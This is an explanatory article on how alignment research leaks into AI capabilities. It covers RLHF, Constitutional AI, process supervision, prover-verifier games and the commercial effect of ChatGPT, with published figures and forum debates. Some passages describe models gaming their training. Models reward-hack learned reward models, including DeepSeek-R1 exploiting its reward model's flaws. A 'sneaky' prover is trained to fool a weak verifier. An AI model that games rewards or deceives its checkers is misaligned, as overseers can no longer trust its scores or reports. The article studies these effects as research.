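# How alignment research leaks into AI capabilities, and how much can be foreseen before publication

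## What counts as an alignment result leaking into capabilities?

Alignment research is work to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend or, in a broader sense of the term, to make them safer. Alignment researchers publish much of their work, and some of it helps the people who build more powerful AI systems. An *alignment result* is a published method, finding, dataset, benchmark or tool whose stated purpose is alignment in either sense. A *leak* is a gain in general capabilities, or in how fast they improve, that an alignment result causes. General capabilities are a model's performance across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding, planning and answering questions.

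Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them in two stages. During pretraining, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. This teaches it a great deal about language and the world, but it learns the habits of an assistant only in the second stage. Much of that stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, lists what the second stage teaches, including both skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and being helpful, honest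 and harmless.

Alignment research has contributed training methods to that second stage, including RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a learned model of human preferences. Alignment research also includes tests for failures such as deception, systems for monitoring models in use, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

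### Safer, or safer and more capable

Much of the vocabulary comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers who want to know whether their work reduces the danger from very powerful AI. It includes a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a chart with a safety metric on one axis and general capabilities on the other. Suppose a researcher starts with model A and wants a better safety score. Models B and C both have one, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. They call this increase in capabilities, a side effect of improving a safety measure, a *capability externality*.

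Hendrycks and Mazeika say that a more intelligent model can avoid mistakes that a less intelligent one makes, but can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously. They object that model C's safety score no longer shows whether it is safer overall. They want researchers to measure and report both safety and capabilities.

One of their plots compares image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with their skill at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those they were built for. The more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detection, even though nobody worked on it. A method that moves a classifier up along that trend makes it no safer than ordinary progress would. Other methods improve detection and leave accuracy nearly unchanged, so a model B is possible, at least in this case.

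Training language models on human preferences can make them more capable. Researchers had begun to use reinforcement learning to fit models to what users like in summarization, question answering and code generation, often under the heading of "human values". But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models. If people score a working program above a broken one, training on their scores pushes the model towards writing working programs. Work on truthfulness can also improve capabilities, because a model can become more truthful by knowing more. It can also do so by becoming more honest or better calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right). Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

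Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, objects that alignment is itself a type of capability, since a brilliant system that won't do what its user wants is useless to that user. On this view, any alignment method with direct applications will attract people who care only about the product. This is partly right, and following instructions is a borderline case. But the objection is much weaker if "capabilities" means performance across ordinary tasks rather than usefulness in general. For example, a model that learns to admit uncertainty may become more useful to its owner without getting better at writing code.

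The line matters in practice in late 2026 because plans for slowing AI development depend on it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the wait, its staff may use the model for safety and security research, but not for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. Such a rule restricts research by its purpose, so it allows an alignment project that happens to yield a better training method.

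Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead classify work by its effect. They want AI companies to disclose how much computing power goes to capabilities work, counting anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundaries too fuzzy for any scheme to track what will really improve capabilities. They would rather label some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI development.

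A capability externality is a property of a method, and its inventors can measure it in their own lab by comparing model C with model A. It leads to a leak only if someone else adopts the method. A leak can also happen without a measurable externality. For example, a paper that explains how part of a network works may not raise any score but still give another team the idea for a better design.

### Five routes

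An alignment result can reach capabilities by five routes:

- **Reuse of a training technique.** Developers take a method that alignment researchers built to train safer behaviour and train other skills with it.
- **Easier use and release.** A better-behaved model is easier to sell and less risky to release, which brings in users and money for the next one.
- **General insight into how networks learn.** A finding about the inner workings of networks suggests a better way to build or train them.
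- **Datasets and benchmarks.** Developers train on data that safety researchers collected, or use a safety benchmark as a target for making models more capable.
- **Shared tools.** Software for alignment experiments makes capabilities experiments quicker or cheaper as well.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, took a narrower scope and described three paths to capabilities from the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. The first is *direct insight*, where an attempt to make a network easier to understand also makes it more capable. They knew of no example at the time. The second is *motivation for new insight*, where an interpretability finding prompts someone to look for an improvement. They cited two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that earlier interpretability work at Anthropic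 had been a core motivation. The third is *support for capabilities work*. For example, if a tool can reliably detect whether a network has learned a certain concept, a developer who wants the network to learn it can test different approaches much faster.

Of the three paths, direct insight and motivation both belong to the general insight route, but they differ in how much work remains between the finding and the capability gain. The third, support for capabilities work, corresponds to shared tools. The three paths leave out easier release, reuse of training techniques and most of what happens to datasets, as one would expect from a field that mainly produces explanations of networks.

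Hobbhahn and Chan discuss a different way benchmarks can cause harm, under the heading "leaking the alignment test set". Companies might train their models to pass a published test for deception, and the test would then reveal little about kinds of deception its designers had not thought of. That makes safety harder to measure without making any model more capable, so it is not a leak in the sense defined above.

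### Other things called "dual use"

People often call leaky research "dual-use", but that term also covers at least two other things. One is misuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that methods for preventing harmful output may easily serve censorship and manipulation. The training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon could also stop it from discussing a massacre. The method would then work as its inventors intended, but for someone with bad aims. This is a serious worry, but it is separate from leaking into capabilities, because the model need not become any better at reasoning or coding.

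The other meaning comes from Steiner, who compares AI research to a strategy game with a tech tree, where each technology that players unlock makes later ones easier to reach. The last technologies on the tree include both superintelligent AI that turns out well and superintelligent AI that turns out badly. Research is dual-use in what Steiner calls the tech tree sense if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. Whether a technology is good or bad depends on the state of the game and on what the other players will do with it. Nuclear technology is dual-use in a simpler way, since it can produce electricity or bombs regardless of who the players are.

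Steiner notes that many people in the field use the term for anything that advances alignment and capabilities together, which is close to what a leak is. The tech tree sense is more demanding because it requires a view about the whole future of the field. It also explains why calling a result a leak doesn't settle whether it is bad. Alignment research that makes existing products 5% better and research that opens up a wholly new capability would both be leaks, but Steiner worries less about the first.

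### The chain behind every leak

An alignment result leaks into capabilities when someone publishes it, other people adopt it, their use of it produces a gain, and that gain would not have come as soon otherwise. A small case from 2023 has all four parts. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document on the model's tests and risks, which described how the safety group ARC Evals had examined the model. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), reading the system card may have inspired AutoGPT's developers, whose program had GPT-4 split a goal into subtasks and work through them on its own. The commenter adds that many others were building similar things, so the difference was probably no more than a few weeks. This is one person's hedged guess, but it shows why a claim about a leak has to include how much sooner the gain came,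 which can be very little even when the other three conditions are met.

Hobbhahn and Chan distinguish several degrees of publication, from sending a private document to a few trusted colleagues to posting on a specialist forum, releasing a preprint and presenting at a large conference. Each step reaches more readers, and a smaller share of them care mainly about alignment. None of these steps can be undone, because readers keep copies and can rebuild a method from memory.

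Withholding material can also make research harder to check. The evaluation nonprofit METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed passages from the public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, saying they could accelerate other AI developers. METR said the cuts removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Outsiders can read the conclusions about risk but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

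Adoption begins when people other than the authors start using a result in their own work or products. A result can't leak until it is adopted, but adoption is also how alignment research does most of its good, because it makes other people's models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he and others founded Anthropic hoping that competitors would take up safety techniques once the company had published them.

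The gain may be a more capable model or faster progress towards one. It counts as an effect of the publication only if it arrives earlier than it would have otherwise. The *counterfactual lead* is how much earlier the field has a result because of the publication. In the AutoGPT story, it is a few weeks at most.

A leak is *foreseeable at publication* if a reader with only the paper and the public knowledge of the day could name who would use the result, for what, and with roughly what gain. The standard is deliberately strict because "somebody might find a use for this" is true of almost any publication and would make every leak foreseeable. Steiner suggests first asking whether other people would also like to use the result, and how one could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. Good answers identify the users and the uses, but the size of the gain is usually harder to predict. In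 March 2023, a reader of the GPT-4 system card could have guessed that hobbyists would build self-directing agents, because some were already doing so, but would have had little basis for predicting how well the agents would work.

### Why ideas matter now

According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has driven most of the growth in model capabilities over the last few years. A leaked idea can therefore matter more than it would if progress came only from larger computers. Kaplan adds that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with his first claim, because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work.

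Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a simple model that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, and doubling computing power alone makes it about 37% faster. An alignment result that saves other researchers some work acts like extra labour. If it made every capabilities researcher 10% more productive, progress would speed up by about 5%. The exponents are rough, and few single papers could have an effect that large, but in the formula, the benefit of a leaked idea depends on how much computing power its users have.

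The ideas that leak can be about data as well as training methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired the public training datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the published model recipes of each year, trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments cover only pretraining, at a scale far below that of commercial models. Even so, they are a reason to take leaks through datasets as seriously as the more obvious leaks through training methods.

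Further training has mattered a great deal too. Kaplan compared models by an index of their final capabilities and by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training begins. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the figures. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and early 2025 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, from the same period, had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, lower than o3. Large gains therefore came after pretraining, in the stage where developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The figures do not show how much of these gains came from methods that began in alignment research.

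## When does a method for training safer models also train stronger ones?

A method for training safer models can also train stronger ones if its users are free to choose what it trains for. RLHF is the clearest case. Its developers wanted to teach machines goals that people can recognize but can't write as a formula. Harmlessness, good prose and useful answers to coding questions are all such goals, and the same algorithm can train for any of them.

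### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a model that already gives passable answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the best one. Researchers collect thousands of these comparisons.

They then train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The scores have to fit the comparisons. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

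P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

loss = −average of log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

over all the comparisons. A pair in which the chosen answer scores two points higher has a loss of about 0.13. If the chosen answer scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, so the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong have the most influence on its training.

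The last step is reinforcement learning on new prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores. The danger is that the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough training, a model can find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call *reward hacking*. They therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and train the model to maximize

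objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, one answer becomes ten times likelier relative to another than it was at the start only if its reward is about 2.3β higher.

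Nothing in these formulas refers to safety. The score r reflects whatever the people making the comparisons preferred, whether that was the less dangerous answer or the better computer program. A *replaceable objective* is a target of training or search that a user can swap for another without changing the method. In RLHF, a user can sometimes do this just by giving the labellers new instructions.

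### From video games to InstructGPT

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, without letting the agents see the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and picked the better clip. The agents learned most of the tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach behaviours for which nobody had a scoring formula, such as a backflip.

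Learning from human ratings was already an established line of research in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues presented their contribution as scaling it up to modern neural networks. In their introduction, they gave a safety reason for doing so: a hand-written reward often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it, a problem they connected to concerns about misaligned AI. They also gave a capabilities reason, which was that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where a clear score existed. They wrote that overcoming this limit "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", so readers could see from the paper itself that the method might have wider uses.

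The same paper contains an early example of swapping the objective. As a control, the researchers replaced the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score in the underlying task, to measure how much worse or better human judgement was than perfect information. The preferences now came from a game's score, but the rest of the algorithm was unchanged.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used human feedback to train language models to continue text in a particular style, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used the same method for summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took the method from those two papers and applied it to almost anything a customer might ask in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and called the result InstructGPT.

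About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some prompts, and GPT-3 first learned to imitate these. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, so each ranking gave the team many pairs of answers to compare. Many of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's models. The team asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

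The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the models were supposed to rely only on the text they were given, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

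Whether this made the model more capable depends on the test. The gain was very large on the ordinary work that the contractors judged. Nearly half of those prompts asked for a piece of writing, and most of the others asked for answers, ideas, conversation or rewriting. But RLHF at first made the model worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for performance lost by making a model safer. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a term to the objective that kept training the model on ordinary text prediction, although it still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

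Some of the improvement also came from making existing abilities easier to use. Contractors preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. In one example, InstructGPT explained what a list in a piece of code was for, while GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, though it did answer the question about half the time. RLHF made the model answer such questions much more reliably, which matters a great deal to a user even if the model has learned nothing new about code.

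In their discussion of broader impacts, Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation, but they did not address whether the method would speed up AI development. Elsewhere, they welcomed RLHF's low alignment tax because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one. They also concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. A product manager could have read this as a business case. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF.

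### Rewarding each step

RLHF leaves open what the reward model should score. For a mathematical problem, it could score the final answer or every step of the reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Under *outcome supervision*, the reward model learns from whether the final answer is right. Under *process supervision*, it learns from people's judgements of each step.

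A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and if it earns rewards only for outcomes, it may eventually learn to exploit the scoring in ways nobody intended. The safety argument for process supervision is that rewarding each step instead trains the model to reason in a way people endorse and can follow.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of difficult competition problems. Labellers marked the steps of each solution in order as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. OpenAI released the resulting dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution in which every step has a 99% chance of being correct scores about 90%.

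To test the reward models, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 other problems and had each reward model choose one per problem. Lightman and colleagues reported in the conference version of the paper that the process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%. The most common answer was correct for 69.6%. The same model wrote all the solutions, so the whole gain came from choosing better ones.

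This comparison was not quite fair to either method. The outcome reward model had about ten times as much training data, while the process reward model's data included many wrong solutions chosen for being convincing. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers and training small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. It also did better on recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% against 63.8% for outcome supervision.

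A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found that process and outcome supervision gave similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues thought their own results differed because of scale, since those results also suggested that a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. They explained the advantage of step labels by noting that these show where an error is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. This helps a reward model learn mathematics whether or not the goal is safety.

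*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) described the result as a *negative alignment tax*, meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added the qualifier "at least in the math domain". The researchers hoped that developers would adopt the safer method because it performed better. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, a negative alignment tax looks much like a capability externality, though here the researchers welcomed it.

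But a reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the results were about improving or eliciting capabilities, and that the link to safety was only an analogy. The objection is fair, because the paper gives reasons to expect safer reasoning from process supervision but measures only how many problems a system solves. Later that year, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of ways to get more out of existing models, included process supervision and put the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%, which matches the relative increase from 72.4% to 78.2%.

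### What happened to process supervision

Developers adopted process supervision, but it has not become the usual way to train reasoning. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards, and that scores from process reward models are often noisy.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in 2025, and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to reward steps also led to reward hacking, and the reward model then needed retraining. To train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek instead used simple rules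 that checked the answer and its format.

This is a documented case of a capabilities developer trying an alignment method and rejecting it. A reader of *Let's Verify Step by Step* could have noticed a reason for caution, since Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They called training the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out. A reward model can be good at choosing among solutions and still be a poor target for training, because training gives the solution-writing model many more chances to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

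In a smaller setting, process rewards, which score individual steps, can still work well in training. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small language model that began at 33.1% accuracy on grade-school problems reached 63.7% with process rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone. When the task is to choose among finished solutions, the advantage of process reward models has sometimes been tiny. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports results for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. A small Qwen model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a large process reward model chose among them well enough to average 69.3% over seven tests. A reward model of the same size that scored whole solutions averaged 68.9%. On MATH, the two reached 88.7% and 88.5%, well above OpenAI's 2023 result.

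DeepSeek's use of rules also makes it harder to judge how much credit RLHF deserves for reasoning models. R1-Zero was trained with a kind of reinforcement learning older than RLHF, in which a program scores the task, much as earlier agents had learned from the points in a video game. RLHF made reinforcement learning possible for tasks that no program could score. By 2022, RLHF research had also shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve the behaviour of a large pretrained language model. This probably encouraged later work, but it is a weaker connection than the reuse of an algorithm.

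DeepSeek still used a learned reward model for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the language model learned to exploit the reward model's flaws, earning higher rewards while doing worse on complex reasoning. An RLHF-style reward can therefore reduce capabilities when the reward model is poor.

### Feedback from models

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and a new objective normally requires new ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced some of the human labelers with a model. They wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harmful answers, using only a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

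Their method has two stages. In the first, researchers give a helpful assistant prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They ask it to criticize each answer against one of the principles and then rewrite it. After several rounds, they train a model on the rewritten answers.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model replaces people in judging harmlessness. The model being trained writes two answers to a prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices help train a reward model. Anthropic used 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 comparisons from people for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback for both.

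In the paper, Bai and colleagues are unusually open about how easily its objective can be replaced. One of their stated motives was to save time by not collecting new human labels "when altering the objective". They call the methods very general and suggest using them to change a model's writing style, tone or personality. They also expected that models could learn helpfulness and instruction-following without human feedback, but left this to future work. They came close to predicting how others would use the method.

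They also warned that by making it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, the method makes it easier to train harmful ones. And because it needs less human feedback, developers could release systems that people have not observed closely enough. These are concerns about misuse and careless release, but a capabilities developer would also want the features behind them, generality and low cost.

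Two years later, DeepSeek used the approach to train DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that reinforcement learning works extremely well where an external tool can check the result, as in some coding and mathematics. For more general tasks, DeepSeek adopted "the constitutional AI approach", citing Bai and colleagues, and used DeepSeek-V3's own votes on answers as feedback for its training. The report says that this significantly improved performance in subjective evaluations, but the passage gives no figure for the gain.

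DeepSeek's stated purpose was broader than harmlessness. The report describes a language model as a processor that can turn unstructured information into rewards, and so help such models improve themselves. The company wanted to find other general methods of this kind to keep advancing capabilities. DeepSeek names the alignment result it reused and says why. The size of the capability gain is much less clear, because better results in subjective evaluations could mean better reasoning, a more pleasing style or both.

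DeepSeek continued to work on model judges in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which tests a reward model meant for many kinds of task. The model's average score rose from 69.9 to 71.0 when it judged each case 32 times and combined the votes. The improvement is modest, but it shows a developer using more computing power to improve the judge. A better judge can provide a better training signal for any task it can assess, including tasks unrelated to safety.

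### Prover–verifier games and GPT-5

OpenAI's work on prover–verifier games also used a model as a judge, but a deliberately weak one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted solutions that people could check. Training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less heavily optimized ones.

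In the game, a large model, the prover, solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is right. The prover's pretraining used roughly a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions whose correctness they know, then train the prover in two roles. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role.

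The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again. Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every wrong solution that a similar model could produce (soundness). In practice, the researchers aim to approximate both.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The helpful prover also became more accurate, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore do better to train without the game.

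The verifier, however, is useful for training other models if it can reliably recognize good answers. In 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, press reports described a similar-sounding "universal verifier" that rates the quality of a model's answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, reports that OpenAI used the verifier in the model that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

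There is very little evidence that prover–verifier games leaked into OpenAI's main product. The Decoder does not mention the games. The connection appears in a forum comment by an anonymous user, ProverEstimator, who asked whether the universal verifier might resemble another alignment proposal, prover–estimator debate, and noted a similarity to prover–verifier games. The user also wrote that it was hard to tell from the sources.

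OpenAI has not settled the question. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article on the model's release, lists GPT-5's training methods as undisclosed. The verifier's role in the olympiad result is also disputed. *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?*, a blog post, gives reasons to doubt that the verifier was the key and points instead to work on estimating uncertainty.

The published game also can't be applied directly to creative writing, because it needs problems with known answers to train the verifier and reward the prover. OpenAI would have had to change the method considerably. It may have done so, or it may have built a model judge in some other way, as DeepSeek did. The public evidence doesn't support counting this case as a leak.

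### Signs in the papers themselves

A reader can look for three signs that a method might be useful for capabilities, all found in these papers: an objective that can be replaced, gains on ordinary tasks and low cost. But these methods are well known partly because other people found uses for them, so we can't tell from them how often a method with all three signs turns out not to be useful for capabilities.

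Whether a method's objective is replaceable depends on what a developer would have to change to train for something unrelated to safety. For RLHF, the developer would change the instructions to the labellers, and for Constitutional AI, a page of principles. In a prover–verifier game, the weak verifier builds the aim of making solutions easy to check into the method. Removing the verifier leaves ordinary training for correct answers, which developers already had.

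Some alignment methods show gains on ordinary tasks when they are first published. InstructGPT did better on customers' everyday requests and process supervision did better in mathematics, and both papers featured these results prominently in their abstracts. Constitutional AI had no comparable result. Its main finding was less harm at a given level of helpfulness, but DeepSeek still reused the method. When a method's objective is easy to replace, the absence of a measured capability gain is therefore weak reassurance, because the gain may appear only after somebody else changes the objective.

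**Low cost.** Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Those figures don't include the contractors' work. With Constitutional AI, a developer could make a new set of comparisons without paying people to label them. Process supervision was much more expensive. OpenAI's dataset contained more than a million step labels before filtering, and Lightman and colleagues wrote that there was no simple way to automate the labeling.

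Process supervision clearly improved performance on an ordinary task but required a lot of human labour. DeepSeek later found it hard to judge steps outside mathematics and hard to keep a model from exploiting the judge. In 2023, a reader could have identified the likely users and uses of process supervision, known how much it helped on MATH, and still greatly overestimated how important it would become in training.

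## How does making models easier to use and release speed up capabilities?

An alignment method can speed up capabilities even if nobody uses it to teach a model new skills. A better-behaved model attracts more users, which brings in revenue, investment and data on what people want from it. The developer spends the money on computing power and staff, so more capable models arrive sooner.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that practical alignment work speeds up AI a great deal by making models easier to use and release. He thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within hours of its release in 2016, newspapers would still be mentioning AI on page 19. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that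 exploded at random.

### From better behaviour to faster progress

OpenAI found with InstructGPT that people prefer better-behaved models, but it is harder to say how many customers such an improvement brings in. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, making it the fastest-growing consumer application until then. But OpenAI had also used a stronger model than GPT-3 and let anyone try it free on a web page, so RLHF did not cause all of the growth.

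Developers don't always get training data from their users. OpenAI used its customers' prompts to train InstructGPT, but when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days to catch misuse and would not train new models on it.

Money takes time to turn into progress. In the formula Tadepalli uses, 5% more computing power and 5% more research labour together make software progress 5% faster, which adds about two and a half weeks of progress a year. But a company can't hire 5% more good researchers as soon as it receives an investment, and it needs some of the money to serve its customers.

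Some of the effect doesn't depend on customers. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that safety and alignment advances almost always shorten the time until very powerful AI, because companies immediately use them to ship products and to build tools for their own developers. Even before a company sells a coding assistant that reliably follows instructions, its engineers can use the assistant to help build its successor. Critch doesn't conclude that all such work is harmful. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public quickly, because it helped people understand what was coming, and he thinks that reaching very powerful AI sooner could sometimes be safer.

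### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

In early 2023, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT would have the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF.

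Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. It turned out that Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, including what companies like Google and Microsoft spent internally. He put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did:

$200–500 billion × 50% × 50% = $50–125 billion

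ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 2–5% of all AI investment, and 8–20% of the part that depended on products. Christiano said he could probably agree with that.

He had also objected that if ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion, so did many other things, and together they would explain far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out that he had wrongly added up the causes' typical effects. If causes are independent, their variances add up instead. For example, if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion and a hundred independent causes each have a typical effect of $10 billion, each cause contributes 10² = 100 to the variance. Together they contribute 10,000, which equals the total variance of investment (100²).

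The two then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment might bring it forward by one or two weeks. If the increase lasted only one year, he expected less than a week. Making all AI research 2–5% faster for a year would add between one and two and a half weeks of progress, so he was assuming that much of the money would have little effect. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

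Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was more likely. He expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to go much more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that this made the money three to five times as important. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for knock-on investment and for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies far more intense. After seeing the UBS estimate, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by another 50%.

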